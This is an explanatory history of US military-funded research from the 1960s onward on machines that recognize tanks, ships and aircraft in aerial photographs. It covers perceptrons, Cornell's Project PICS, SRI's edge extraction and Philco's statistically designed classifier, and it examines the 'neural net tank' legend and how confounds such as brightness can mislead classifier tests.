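# Military-Funded Research on Recognizing Tanks in Aerial Photographs, 1960s to 1990s

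## Why the military wanted machines to search aerial photographs, and how a perceptron works

The tank story is a cautionary tale about machine learning. In the usual telling, the US Army wants a neural network (a program that learns to sort images from labeled examples) to pick out photographs of woods with tanks hidden in them. The network gets every photograph right, including some it never trained on, and then fails on a new batch. It had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks, because all the tank photographs were taken in one kind of weather and all the empty ones in another.

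Nobody has produced a source for this tale, and the versions collected in the web essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* contradict one another on almost every detail. But the US military did pay for machines to find tanks in aerial photographs, from about 1960 into the 1990s, and the people who built them wrote reports. So we can ask what those programs built, how they tested it, and what they found.

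### More film than anyone could look at

The sponsors wanted machines because their photo interpreters, the specialists who examine reconnaissance film and report what is on it, had too much work. By 1960 the CIA's interpreters were keeping up only by working overtime. Their chief was Arthur Lundahl, whose organization became the National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC) in January 1961. *Undercover Algorithm* (O'Connor, 2022), a history based on declassified CIA papers, quotes his estimate that the staff worked 200,000 hours of overtime in a single building, even though their number had grown from about 60 to about 225 by 1958. They worked around the clock each time a U-2 spy plane came back from the Soviet Union.

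On August 18, 1960, the first successful CORONA satellite mission returned film covering more Soviet territory than all the U-2 overflights combined, though at much lower resolution. Less than two months later, Lundahl sent the CIA's deputy director for intelligence a memo with three objectives for the center. It would find out whether optical and electronic instruments could distinguish objects outside the normal range of human vision, build instruments to show that a machine could tell man-made features from natural ones, and eventually develop equipment for locating specific shapes "as a means of target recognition." Lundahl moved part of his 1961 operating budget to start the work.

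The Cuban Missile Crisis made matters worse because interpreters had to look at the same places over and over. O'Connor recounts that Navy and Air Force pilots flew 168 low-level missions over known sites in Cuba in under 25 days. NPIC's *National Photographic Interpretation Center Technical Development Program June 1963* (1963) said that the work had reached a "performance plateau." On their first look at the film, highly trained people were going through huge numbers of frames that showed nothing, or nothing new. The planning staff argued that changing this required a machine that examined the image itself, rather than better viewers and film transports. Their tentative first goal was a system that would scan film quickly and mark the photographs likely to matter.

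Engineers came to call this imagery screening, and it requires much less of a machine than interpretation does. Suppose that 10 frames in 1,000 contain a target, and that a machine flags 9 of those 10 along with a tenth of the empty frames. The interpreter then looks at 108 frames instead of 1,000. Even a fairly poor classifier can therefore greatly reduce the interpreter's work, although 99 of the 108 frames are false alarms and one target goes unseen. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the missed target was.

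Murray (1961), in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, thought it would be worthwhile to have a machine scan large amounts of mostly uninteresting film for just one kind of object or terrain. Holmes, Leland and Richmond (1962), in *Design of a photo interpretation automaton*, thought it unlikely that a machine could fully interpret an aerial photograph, but that a preliminary sorting might be worthwhile if it reduced the amount of film people had to examine and spared them some boredom and fatigue.

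All three services paid for such work, and so did the CIA:

- **Navy.** The Office of Naval Research funded Murray's experiments at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York. Together with the Bureau of Naval Weapons, it also sponsored the laboratory's device for feeding photographs into an IBM 704 computer.
- **Air Force.** An Air Force study contract of late 1960 led to Conflex I, a "conditioned reflex" computer whose builders finished a prototype in November 1962. The Rome Air Development Center, also in New York State, had its own target recognition projects.
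- **Army.** For the Army's signal laboratory at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, engineers at the Stanford Research Institute in California began a small recognition machine with an 8-by-8 grid of sensors. According to SRI's *Graphical Data Processing Research Study and Experimental Investigation*, they planned to try perceptron logic in it first. Two employees of the Army's mapping research agency, GIMRADA, prompted the work that Hawkins and Munsey, in *Automatic Photo Reading*, describe: a way of finding cars in aerial photographs by using high-contrast film itself to make the yes-or-no decisions.
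- **CIA.** NPIC took an interest in the perceptron in March 1963, when the Navy was about to stop funding it. Members of the planning staff attended briefings on the perceptron and on Conflex. As the CIA's *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963) records, they thought this type of machine more promising for reconnaissance film than purely digital scanning.

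### How a perceptron works

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell laboratory, conceived the perceptron in the late 1950s as a model of how a brain might perceive. Rosenblatt (1958) promised a machine that would identify its surroundings "without any human training or control." The perceptrons that the Navy paid to test on targets fell short of this, because a trainer had to indicate when their answers were wrong.

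The CIA file contains a kit for working a perceptron by hand, which is a good way to see what the machine does. The kit, "Paper Perceptron," dated June 25, 1962, is a short explanation with six sheets of diagrams and tables. Its unnamed writer complained that talk of learning and random connections had obscured a simple idea. The paper machine separates the letter P from the letter E, with each letter in four positions, P1 to P4 and E1 to E4. It has four parts.

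**Sensors.** Each letter is a pattern of dots on a grid. A dot stands for a light sensor that is on.

Each of the ten detectors is a paper mask with clear squares scattered across it, and the masks never change. The user lays a mask over a letter and counts the dots that show through. If the count is 4 or more, the detector fires and its output is 1; otherwise its output is 0. For P1, the ten counts are 2, 2, 3, 2, 4, 3, 5, 4, 3 and 3, so only detectors 5, 7 and 8 fire. An element like this, which compares a sum with a set value and gives one of two outputs, is called a threshold unit.

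**Weights.** Every detector has a number attached to it, positive or negative, and these ten numbers are the only things that training alters.

**Response.** The machine adds the weights of the detectors that fired to a fixed term of 10:

sum = 10 + (weights of the detectors that fired)

A positive sum means P and a negative sum means E.

Training starts with all ten weights at zero. The first letter, P1, gives a sum of 10, and the machine correctly outputs P, but only because the fixed term happens to favor P. The next letter, E1, fires detectors 2, 5 and 6. The sum is again 10, so the machine incorrectly outputs P.

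The correction rule moves the sum as far onto the correct side of zero as it was on the wrong side. Here the sum should go from +10 to −10, a change of 20. The three detectors that fired share this change equally, since the others did not contribute to the error. Twenty divided by three is about 6.7, which the writer rounded to 7, so the weights of detectors 2, 5 and 6 each go from 0 to −7. The sum for E1 becomes 10 − 21 = −11, and the machine's output is now E.

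The next few corrections on the training sheet run as follows.

| Letter | Detectors that fire | Sum before | Change to each weight | Sum after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 2, 5, 6 | 10 | −7 | −11 |
| P2 | 1, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | −4 | +1 | 3 |
| E3 | 3, 7, 10 | 12 | −8 | −12 |
| E4 | 7, 8 | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| P1 | 5, 7, 8 | −10 | +7 | 11 |

In the last row, P1 is wrong, although it was right at the start and no correction had been made for it since. P1 shares detector 5 with E1, detector 7 with E3, and detectors 7 and 8 with E4, and the corrections for those letters lowered its sum from 10 to −10. Because correcting one letter can make another wrong, the trainer has to go through the whole set repeatedly. The sheet shows about two dozen corrections before all eight letters are right.

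In the finished machine, the weights of detectors 1 to 10 are −1, −12, −3, −7, 4, −4, −6, −5, 6 and −3. The P's now give sums between 1 and 5, and the E's give sums between −3 and −1. P4 fires only detector 8, for a sum of 10 − 5 = 5. E4 fires detectors 7 and 8, for a sum of 10 − 5 − 6 = −1. The machine distinguishes these two only by whether at least four dots show through mask 7.

Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, the machine in Murray's experiments, worked the same way, with 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 grid. That is still very coarse for an aerial photograph, and each sensor registered only black or white. Variation in the image was a more serious problem. Just two letters in four positions had required ten detectors and many rounds of correction, and a vehicle on film can appear at any position, angle and size. NPIC's planners saw this as the limitation common to all perceptron-like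 machines, and noted that most developers had turned to standardizing the image before the classifier received it, a step called preprocessing. Holmes and colleagues also ranked deciding where an object begins and ends in a photograph among the hardest tasks, since a perceptron cannot do this by itself.

### Training examples, new examples and confounds

The Paper Perceptron scores eight out of eight, but the trainer used all eight letters to set the weights. The score therefore shows only that the weights fit those eight patterns, not whether the perceptron could tell a P in a fifth position from an E.

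In fact the score shows even less than that. Adding and subtracting multiples of any seven of the eight firing patterns will never reproduce the eighth; in the language of algebra, they are linearly independent. It follows that some set of weights will give the eight letters any labels one likes. Someone could put P1, P2, E1 and E2 in one class and the other four letters in the second, a division with no sense to it at all, and there would still be weights that got all eight right. A perfect fit to a handful of examples is therefore compatible with having found nothing general about them. (The writer of the kit made no larger claim for it, and described the exercise as an exposition of principles.)

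The standard remedy is to set the weights using one group of examples, the training set, and then measure the errors on a separate group, the test set. A classifier that has only memorized its training set will do badly on the test set. Murray pointed out that this matters most for false alarms. Training may cover a large fraction of the ways a target can look, but it can cover only a small sample of the practically endless things that are not targets, so the machine has to reject kinds of objects that were not in its training set.

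But a test set also has a weakness, which is central to the tank story. In an invented example, a photographer takes 50 pictures of tanks at the edge of a wood on a bright morning, using one roll of film. The tanks leave, clouds come over, and the photographer takes 50 pictures of the empty wood on a second roll. On a scale from 0 to 100, each tank picture has an average brightness between 60 and 80, and each empty one between 20 and 40.

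A careful researcher now shuffles each group and splits it in half, so the training set and the test set each have 25 tank pictures and 25 empty ones. Suppose the classifier learns the rule "brighter than 50 means tank," and it gets every picture in both sets right. The odds of getting all 50 test pictures right by tossing coins are about one in a quadrillion, so the test rules out luck. It also rules out memorizing, because the classifier was not trained on those pictures, but the rule still depends on brightness, not on whether there is a tank.

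Brightness is a confound here, meaning a feature that differs between the target and non-target images in the data but has no connection with the target. The test set could not expose it because the test pictures came from the same two rolls and differed in brightness in the same way. Adding 5,000 more pictures from the same morning and afternoon would not help, because the score would still be perfect. A test set in which brightness did not predict whether a tank was present would expose the rule. For example, if 50 new pictures were taken on another bright day, 25 of them with tanks, the rule would label all 50 as tanks and be wrong on half of them, which is no better than guessing.

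A perceptron could easily end up sorting photographs by brightness. If every detector has the same positive weight, the sum depends only on how many detectors fired, and more of them fire when more light reaches the sensors. With a suitable fixed term, the machine is then a crude light meter. Several tellers of the tank story blame a difference in brightness. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, on two rolls of film that someone had developed differently, and the computer scientist Fernando Pereira on training and test sets that shared a difference in average intensity. Minsky did not name the laboratory or give a date, and Pereira asked whether the incident had ever happened.

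Researchers describing their own data provide better evidence that the trap is real. The same essay quotes Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher whose team photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol. The specimens were in boxes sorted by class, and the student workers photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol in different patterns on different days, so each class had its own bubble pattern. The classifier was surprisingly good. Then the team mapped which parts of each picture influenced its output, and found that it was identifying the classes by the bubbles rather than the insects.

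Dietterich advised randomizing the order of the work, "even if you don't know what you are controlling for." For tanks, that would mean photographing woods with and without them in the same light, on several days, in no fixed order. A researcher who has to use existing pictures can reserve whole rolls or days for the test set, rather than a random half of the pictures, provided that each roll or day includes both tanks and empty ground. It also helps to remove differences in overall brightness from the images before giving them to the classifier. The classifier then can't sort them by brightness, but it can still use any other difference between the two rolls, such as the direction of the shadows.

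## Perceptron tests on drawn silhouettes of tanks, ships and aircraft, 1960 to 1963

The Mark I Perceptron could not handle ordinary aerial photographs. According to Murray, its coarse black-or-white sensors tended to turn a good photograph into "an unintelligible hodgepodge of black spots." (O'Connor describes the sensors as able to perceive differences in the gray scale, but Murray, who was running the machine, wrote that it had no gray scale.) Murray and his colleague John Hay therefore tested it on letters, then geometric figures, and finally silhouettes traced from aerial photographs. Murray thought this was fair for preliminary work because the poor sensors were a limitation of the Mark I, not of perceptrons in general.

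### Letters and figures

In each experiment Murray trained the machine to respond to one shape, the target. He then projected the target and other shapes at various places in its field of view, always upright. With X as the target, the machine responded in all 10 trials with an X and in 53 of the 90 trials with other letters, a false alarm rate of 59 percent. It responded to every E and every O but to only one K in ten, although to a reader a K looks much more like an X than an E or an O does.

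Murray next tried a cross, a circle, a square, a triangle, a hatchwork of lines and a scatter of dots. With the circle as the target, the machine responded to all 79 circles and to 29 percent of everything else. The square caused the most trouble, with 17 false alarms in 24 trials, and Murray pointed out that it is the figure most like a circle. With the cross as the target, the machine responded to all 78 crosses and to 17 percent of the rest. The square and the triangle each set off a false alarm in 7 of 24 trials, or 29 percent, and the lines did so in 10 of 49, or 20 percent. Murray wrote that the machine had the most difficulty with the lines because they contain many accidental X's, but they gave the largest count only because he projected them about twice as often.

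He tried two remedies for false alarms. The first was to project each pattern in four positions and combine the four responses into one answer. This cut the false alarm rate from 27 to 3 percent for the cross, but only from 47 to 33 percent for the circle, and the machine now missed two of six circles. The second was negative training, which means correcting the machine when it responds to non-targets as well as when it misses targets. After a little negative training, and with each pattern projected in four positions, the cross-trained machine responded to all six crosses and gave no false alarms in 30 trials.

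But negative training made the cross harder to detect when Murray projected two figures at once. On a single look, a machine without negative training found the cross in 93 percent of the pairs that included one. After negative training on circles, lines and dots, that fell to 65 percent. The machine did worst when the cross appeared with one of those three figures, finding it in 19 of 36 trials, against 20 of 24 when the companion was a square or a triangle, on which it had no training. This would be expected from a weighted sum, because training against circles lowers the weights of the detectors that circles set off, so a circle anywhere in the picture reduces the total, even if there is a cross beside it. Murray had given the machine only one cycle of training, and he expected that more cycles, alternating targets and non-targets, would recover much of the loss.

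### Silhouettes traced from photographs

To make more realistic targets, Murray's team traced objects from aerial photographs, filled in the outlines as solid silhouettes, and copied them onto 35-millimeter slides. A second projector added a background of lines or dots. The coarse sensors broke the lines or dots into splotches, which Murray considered a suitable stand-in for clutter such as sunlight glinting on the sea.

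One experiment used a ship as its target, and another used an aircraft in a revetment, the protective bank that airfields build around parked planes.

| Target in training | Image in the test | Target responses |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | Ship alone | 12 of 12 |
| Ship | Ship on lines | 10 of 12 |
| Ship | Ship on dots | 10 of 12 |
| Ship | Lines alone | 3 of 12 |
| Ship | Dots alone | 0 of 12 |
| Aircraft in revetment | Aircraft in revetment | 11 of 12 |
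| Aircraft in revetment | Empty revetment | 0 of 12 |
| Aircraft in revetment | Aircraft alone | 2 of 12 |
| Aircraft in revetment | Sheds and trenches | 0 of 12 |

The detection rate for ships in clutter was therefore 83 percent, with false alarms in 3 of 24 trials on clutter alone. The samples were small, and the 12 trials in a row all used one drawing of a ship, in one orientation, at 12 places in the field of view. The experiment tested whether the machine could find a familiar pattern in a new position against a messy background, and it mostly could.

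The revetment experiment has better controls, since Murray tested the plane and the revetment separately and the machine rejected each nearly every time. But the two together cover more of the picture than either does alone, and a perceptron can respond to the amount of dark on its sensors. The sheds and trenches would rule that out only if they covered at least as much of the picture as the target did, and Murray gave no figures for this.

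He also trained the machine on a "tank farm," a regular grid of dots representing fuel storage tanks seen from above, to test whether a perceptron could respond to regular spacing rather than to an outline. It responded to the full grid in all 20 trials at the training size, and in 80 percent of trials with a fragment of four tanks by six. When Murray shrank the full grid to six-tenths of its size, the rate fell to 40 percent. A background of dots did not lower the rate, but with the hatched lines behind the grid, the machine responded in only 20 percent of trials. Every image in this set contained the grid, so the test could not measure false alarms.

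None of Murray's targets was an armored vehicle.

### Project PICS: from a photograph to a silhouette

Cornell next set out to extract silhouettes from real photographs by machine, in an effort called Project PICS. Its engineers presented the work in Washington on December 20, 1962. Reviewers blacked out names throughout the CIA file that holds the slides, but Murray cites a November 1960 Cornell report on the same project, so the work can safely be attributed to that laboratory. Holmes and colleagues also described the planned system in detail in December 1962. The perceptron would perform only the last of its four steps.

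**Detection.** A facsimile scanner sampled the photograph 50 times to the inch and passed each sample to an IBM 704 computer as one of 16 levels of intensity. The program then drew an imaginary square frame around every point and compared the point with its frame. If A is the intensity of the point, m the average intensity along the frame, and σ the standard deviation there (a measure of how much the frame varies), the program marked the point as part of an object when

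A > m + max(1, Kσ)  or  A < m − max(1, Kσ)

Holmes and colleagues set K to 2. When the frame has an average intensity of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the program marks the point if its intensity is above 9 or below 3. In a very even stretch of ground, the standard deviation is close to zero, and the 1 in the formula stops the program from marking every tiny fluctuation.

Overall brightness does not affect this rule. If the whole photograph becomes two levels brighter, A and m both rise by two and σ stays the same, so the program marks the same points, as long as no value goes past the end of the 16-level scale. The rule does need a frame of about the right size. On one photograph, a frame 8 points wide broke the buildings into segments, a 16-point frame reproduced them well, and a 32-point frame ran them together. But only the 32-point frame picked up a seaplane ramp. The plan was therefore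 to run several frame sizes and have the classifier reject the distorted versions.

Some objects have the same intensity as the ground and show up only by their edges. For these, the program measured how fast the intensity changed horizontally and vertically, then added three-eighths of the smaller change to the larger. This approximates the result from Pythagoras without computing a square root at every point. For changes of 4 and 3, it gives 5.125 instead of 5. Another routine closed gaps in an outline by filling in points that were almost strong enough to count as edges and lay next to edge points.

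G. E. Richmond, one of the engineers, devised a routine that isolated each object by tracing through its inside and copying it into its own frame.

The program standardized each object by moving its center of gravity to the middle of the frame, turning it until one of its principal axes was vertical, and scaling it to a fixed maximum dimension. Because an axis has two ends, an airplane could still come out nose up or nose down. In one demonstration, the program enlarged a small clump of stray points into a shape like a building. Holmes and colleagues noted that the program recorded how much it had enlarged each object, and that this would prevent the mistake.

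A perceptron, or a similar device that compares a weighted sum with a threshold, would then classify the black-on-white shapes. Its inputs could be the outputs of Rosenblatt's random detectors or measurements such as area and greatest length.

Holmes and colleagues called detection by far the most difficult part. It was also slow. Objects held together better if the program smoothed the picture, and the CIA file includes a paper by W. D. Fryer and Richmond on doing this faster. Smoothing a grid of 100 by 100 points directly, with a filter reaching 10 points in each direction, took 4,410,000 operations. By smoothing along the rows and then along the columns, they reduced this to 420,000. O'Connor puts the speed of the IBM 704 at about 4,000 operations a second, which would make the difference one of 18 minutes against a little under two. At 50 points to the inch, the grid covers a piece of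 photograph two inches square. (Fryer and Richmond went on to a further shortcut that saved much more.)

### What 59 out of 60 tanks means

The Washington slides include the results of a recognition experiment on "synthesized objects," the engineers' label for made-up shapes of the kind the first three stages were supposed to produce.

| Class | Shapes | Correct | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu-104 (Soviet airliner) | 60 | 60 | 100.0 |
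| Il-18 (Soviet airliner) | 60 | 60 | 100.0 |
| LA 60 (aircraft) | 60 | 60 | 100.0 |
| F-102 (American fighter) | 60 | 60 | 100.0 |
| Ships | 60 | 59 | 98.3 |
| Buildings | 90 | 86 | 95.6 |
| Tanks | 60 | 59 | 98.3 |
| All objects | 450 | 444 | 98.7 |
| Other shapes, correctly rejected | 270 | 262 | 97.0 |

The scanned text of the slide shows 90.7 percent for all objects. That must be an error, since 444 out of 450 is 98.7 percent and the same slide gives the detection probability as .987. The machine wrongly accepted 8 of the 270 other shapes, a false alarm rate of 3 percent.

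The "tanks" were probably not armored vehicles. The slides do not define the class, but Holmes and colleagues give "buildings, aircraft, ships, and tanks" as examples of simple objects, and a few lines later list the compact ones as "aircraft, storage tanks, buildings, runways." Murray's tanks were also storage tanks. From above, a storage tank is a disc, which should be one of the easier shapes to tell from an airplane or a ship. If the 60 shapes were storage tanks, the most impressive early figure for tank recognition does not measure recognition of armored vehicles, the kind of tank in the tank story.

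Whatever the shapes were, the experiment is good evidence only that a weighted sum and a threshold can separate clean outlines of a few kinds of object, including four types of aircraft, after someone has found the objects, cut them out and lined them up. The slides give no division into training and test sets, so the machine may have trained on some of the shapes it was scored on. Holmes and colleagues wrote that their data on synthesized patterns was insufficient for an explicit statement of capability at any reasonable level of confidence.

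The experiment cannot show that the system would find a tank or any other object in a photograph. The demonstrations on real photographs produced broken buildings, merged buildings and a clump of dots in the shape of a building, but the recognition scores come from shapes without those faults. Two of the slides are "edited" versions of the originals, and at least one of the detection filters ran on an edited version. No caption explains the editing. The test shapes were black on white, with no differences in lighting, weather or film, so the classifier could not have sorted them by the brightness of the day. A high score on them is therefore no evidence that it wouldn't sort photographs that way.

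The 3 percent false-alarm rate applies to each shape, but an interpreter receives whole frames. Suppose that a frame has no targets in it but that the first three stages cut 100 shapes out of it, such as sheds, ponds and patches of shadow. If the errors are independent, the machine will raise an average of three false alarms on such a frame, and only about one empty frame in 20 will get through without any. That would be nearly useless for imagery screening, where the whole purpose is to set empty frames aside. With 10 shapes to a frame, about three-quarters of the empty frames would get through. The system's value therefore depended on how many non-target shapes the detection stage let through. Holmes and colleagues had yet to measure this, and they put it first on their list of remaining work.

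### The CIA's verdict

O'Connor recounts that on March 11, 1963, Lundahl asked John Cain, who ran research and development at NPIC, whether they wanted to support the perceptron. The planning staff sent Lundahl its assessment on April 2, after the March briefings on the perceptron and its rival, Conflex.

The staff described the perceptron work as a "conservative" program of fundamental research that was unlikely to yield usable hardware soon. They also considered it the primary reference for everyone else in the field, because it had a broad base and a large amount of completed investigation. They noted that the program's main effort had moved to preprocessing, with the perceptron itself doing only the final recognition. They thought the principle needed further development before most of the effort could go into applications, and that younger and more aggressive groups, such as the builders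 of Conflex, might well produce the first practical devices.

In their report, the staff recommended definite support for one effort and more investigation before a decision on a second. Reviewers blacked out the names, so it is hard to tell which recommendation applied to which effort. The staff also noted that the Air Force was still paying for one program, while the other would end in June because the Navy could no longer fund it. According to O'Connor's account of Lundahl's question, the program losing its Navy money was the perceptron. NPIC did take it up, and O'Connor dates the end of its perceptron research to a January 1966 contract for a different target recognition system. The Mark I went to the Smithsonian the following year.

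### Outlines from real photographs at SRI

In the spring of 1960, engineers at the Stanford Research Institute, working for the Army, had started with real aerial photographs rather than drawn silhouettes. They tried to reduce the photographs to outlines simple enough for a machine, using film and a darkroom instead of a computer. They wanted to find and catalog features such as road junctions and oil tanks.

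According to SRI, the engineers first printed the photograph at higher and higher contrast until every gray had become black or white, but this lost too many of the objects. They then made a positive and a negative of the same photograph, matched so exactly that they canceled out to an even gray when laid together. With the two films back to back, a small gap separated the images, and light coming in at an angle leaked through wherever the original had a sharp change of tone. The engineers put the pair on a turntable over unexposed film and spun it about 12 times a minute under a lamp, so that light leaked through on every side of each object in turn. This produced a black-and-white drawing of the edges in the photograph.

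The width of the gap determined how much detail the drawing kept. At 0.02 inch, the drawing included even the grain of the original print. At 0.085 inch, the larger outlines became bold and the fine detail disappeared, along with some of the targets. Six oil tanks with images 0.05 inch across vanished, while tanks with images twice that size showed up fairly well. Buildings and other man-made structures kept their outlines, but natural features, which have irregular edges, mostly faded out.

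SRI had no recognition results for these pictures because the small machine that was to classify them was only 40 percent built. Like the engineers at Cornell, those at SRI expected a perceptron to be good only for the last step, after several stages of other processing. They also noticed a problem that drawn silhouettes could not have revealed. When a building's roof was as bright as the ground around it, only its shadow produced edges in the photograph, so the process drew half an outline. Canceling the grays had removed overall brightness from the picture, but the remaining shape still depended on the sun's position.

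## Philco's tank detector for the US Army, 1962 to 1964

By 1962 a group at Philco, an electronics company in the Philadelphia area, was working for the US Army on a machine to find tanks, meaning armored vehicles, in aerial photographs. In *System Considerations for Automatic Imagery Screening*, Harley, Kanal and Randall (1968) listed armored vehicles first among battlefield targets and remarked that oil tanks "seem to be a favorite object" for recognition experiments because of their symmetry. An armored vehicle can point in any direction, so the Philco machine had to look for it in many orientations.

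T. J. Harley, Laveen Kanal and three colleagues wrote the project's 1962 report, *Semi-Automatic Imagery Screening Research Study and Experimental Investigation*. The title has the same form as SRI's report for the Army's signal laboratory at Fort Monmouth, which may mean that the two projects had the same sponsor. (Kanal later mentioned only "the U.S. Army agency.")

Two years before publishing a classifier, the group was already looking for ways to correct a photograph for altitude and brightness before classifying it. They considered reducing objects to silhouettes, a step called "lineness editing," and the Laplacian, which compares each point of an image with its neighbors and keeps only the difference. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, they considered the Laplacian because it removes overall brightness and gradual changes across a picture, such as a field that darkens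 toward one side, which they thought mattered little in screening.

### Patches and votes

Kanal described the classifier's origins in his foreword to a 1991 book, *Artificial Neural Networks and Statistical Pattern Recognition*. Rosenblatt had worked with networks that had several levels of threshold units, but nobody had a dependable way to train them. Kanal called a paper on the subject by Block, Knight and Rosenblatt "murky indeed," and wrote that it gave no procedure that was sure to settle on an answer. In 1962 and 1963, the Philco group therefore decided to build a network with more than one level and calculate its weights instead of training them. Kanal and Randall published the method in *Recognition system design by statistical analysis* (1964).

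Harley, Kanal and Randall later gave an example of how such a network could cover a vehicle. They allowed 12 by 25 feet for the vehicle and a small border. With one image point to the foot, this makes a window of 300 points. They divided the window into 27 patches of 5 by 6 points, each overlapping its neighbors by about half, so that three patches fit across the window and nine along it. Every patch has its own threshold unit, which adds up the 30 points in the patch after multiplying each by a weight:

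patch score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀x₃₀

If the score exceeds the unit's threshold, its output y is 1, a vote for "tank." Otherwise the output is 0. A second-level unit then adds up the 27 votes, with a weight for each:

total = v₁y₁ + v₂y₂ + … + v₂₇y₂₇

If the total exceeds a final threshold, the machine reports a tank. (Kanal counted differently in 1991, when he described the patch units as feeding two further levels, although the group had called its networks two-layer.)

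Each patch has a threshold, so it can contribute no more than its vote, and a bright reflection in one corner can't outweigh everything else in the window. Without the thresholds, the two formulas would combine into a single weighted sum of the 300 points, like a perceptron's.

The patch units also differ from the detectors in Rosenblatt's machine, which sampled scattered points and never changed. Harley, Kanal and Randall compared their method with the one in some commercial print readers, which recognized the separate strokes of a letter and then identified the letter from them. Nobody could list the equivalent features of a tank in advance, but the engineers thought it realistic to assume that each telling detail would lie within a small area. They used the statistics of sample images to determine what each patch unit should respond to.

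### Calculating the weights

Statistical design means working out the weights directly from the averages and variability of the sample images. A well-known rule for this is Fisher's discriminant, which the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1936. It selects the weights that push the average scores of the two groups as far apart as possible, compared with how much the scores vary within each group. In symbols,

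w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₂)

where m₁ is the list of average values in the tank samples, m₂ is the same list for the other samples, and S records how much the points vary within a group and how far they vary together. If the points vary independently, the weight of each is simply the difference between its two averages divided by its variance.

Suppose a patch has only two points. The first averages 8 in tank pictures and 4 in other pictures, with a variance of 4. The second averages 5 and 3, with a variance of 1. The weights are 4/4 = 1 and 2/1 = 2. The second point gets twice the weight because it varies less, even though its averages differ by only half as much. A typical tank scores 8 + 2 × 5 = 18 and a typical non-tank scores 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the designer might set the threshold at 14. If the two points tended to rise and fall together, S would change the weights so that the same evidence wasn't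 counted twice.

Harley, Kanal and Randall saw no advantage in training a machine by correcting its errors when all the samples were available from the start. They argued that going through a fixed set of samples repeatedly could at best produce a result that a suitable calculation would give in one operation, and that many of the learning rules then in use would eventually produce the equivalent of Fisher's discriminant. Training also required storing every sample and retrieving it on each pass. They made exceptions for samples that arrive one at a time and for statistics that keep changing.

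This is a good argument against rules that minimize the average squared error, which end up at Fisher's answer. It is weaker against Rosenblatt's correction rule, which stops as soon as it finds weights that make no mistakes on the training set, even if they differ from Fisher's. It also has little bearing on adjusting two levels of weights together, for which the group had no good method to compare with its own. By 1991 Kanal himself wrote that trainable multilayer networks had come back to dominate the field.

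The group also had a more practical reason for using patches: it expected to have few pictures of enemy tanks. A single weighted sum over the window needs 300 weights, while a quadratic formula, which also weights every pair of points, needs about 45,000. The quadratic formula is more powerful in principle, but with a small sample its weights are estimated so poorly that it may do worse than the simple sum.

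The patch method has 837 weights (27 sets of 30 and a final set of 27), but the designer never has to estimate more than 30 at once. The designer uses the same tank pictures for all 27 patches. Harley, Kanal and Randall judged the task to be about as difficult as designing one weighted sum for a target of 57 points.

The second level needed its own samples. A patch unit does better on the pictures used to set its weights than on new ones, so second-level weights calculated from those same pictures would count its vote too heavily. Harley, Kanal and Randall illustrated the difference with a graph of one patch unit's scores, in which the unit was considerably more accurate on the original samples than on independent ones. The general principle was already in print when the project began. *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments*, published in the Bell System's technical journal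 in March 1962, treated designing a recognition machine and testing it as two distinct steps.

### What a small test could establish

In 1964, Kanal and Randall presented their work at the Association for Computing Machinery's national conference and, on August 26, at WESCON, an electronics convention, under the title "Target Detection in Aerial Photography." They used small aerial photographs reduced to black and white. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen notes that the paper matches the tank story in some ways, including the number of images. In 2017, Jeff Kaufman added the paper to his 2015 post *Detecting Tanks* as a possible source of the story.

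An experiment of that size could show that the method was promising, but not that it was ready for reconnaissance film. In the usual version of the story, the researchers test their network on 50 pictures without tanks and get no false alarms. Even if all 50 are independent and typical, this result shows with 95 percent confidence only that the false alarm rate is below about 6 percent. At 6 percent per window, a machine that examined a million windows in a frame could raise about 60,000 false alarms.

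### Could the machine have learned the brightness of the day?

A statistically designed classifier can still rely on a confound. If all the tank pictures are bright and all the others are dark, the averages differ at every point and Fisher's formula will use that difference. The less brightness varies within each group, the more weight the formula gives it. Whether Philco's machine could have made this mistake therefore depends on the preprocessing and the photographs.

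The Laplacian does remove overall brightness, as a small example shows. In the 3-by-3 version that Florida State University's *Microscopy Primer* describes, a point combines with its eight neighbors. One common form multiplies the center by 8 and subtracts the neighbors:

L = 8 × center − (sum of the eight neighbors)

If the center point is 30 and each of the eight points around it is 20, L is 240 − 160 = 80. The machine reduces the picture to black and white by comparing L with a threshold and recording a 1 if L is higher.

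| Change to the picture | Center | Each neighbor | L | Output, threshold 0 | Output, threshold 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| Add 40 to every point | 70 | 60 | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| Double every point | 60 | 40 | 160 | 1 | 1 |

Adding 40 to every point leaves L unchanged, because the center adds eight times 40 and the neighbors together subtract the same amount. Doubling every point doubles the contrast between the center and its surroundings, so L doubles. With a threshold of 100, this changes the output from 0 to 1, even though the scene is the same.

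A threshold of exactly zero would avoid this, since doubling a number does not change its sign. But on even ground, where L should be about zero, film grain would then determine every output. An engineer who wants a clean picture will probably set the threshold higher, which makes the output depend on contrast again. Unlike a Laplacian with a fixed threshold, Cornell's rule for marking points partly corrected for changes in contrast, because it measured each point's difference from its surroundings against the variation in those surroundings, and a change in contrast affects both.

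Whether a change in daylight adds a constant to the scanned values or multiplies them depends on what the scanner measures. Doubling the light on a scene doubles the light from every part of it, but film responds roughly to the logarithm of the light, so its density shifts by about the same amount everywhere. The Laplacian will cancel most of that shift if the scanner measures density, but if it measures the light that passes through the film, the change is a multiplication again. Developing two rolls differently, as in Minsky's version of the tank story, alters the contrast whichever of these the scanner measures.

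A classifier could easily exploit this. For example, 60 of the 300 points in a typical window might exceed the threshold on a high-contrast photograph, but only 30 on a flat one. If all the tank samples came from high-contrast photographs and all the others from flat ones, a machine could separate the two groups just by counting the marked points. Such a machine would be detecting contrast, and would be as useless for finding tanks as one that detected brightness.

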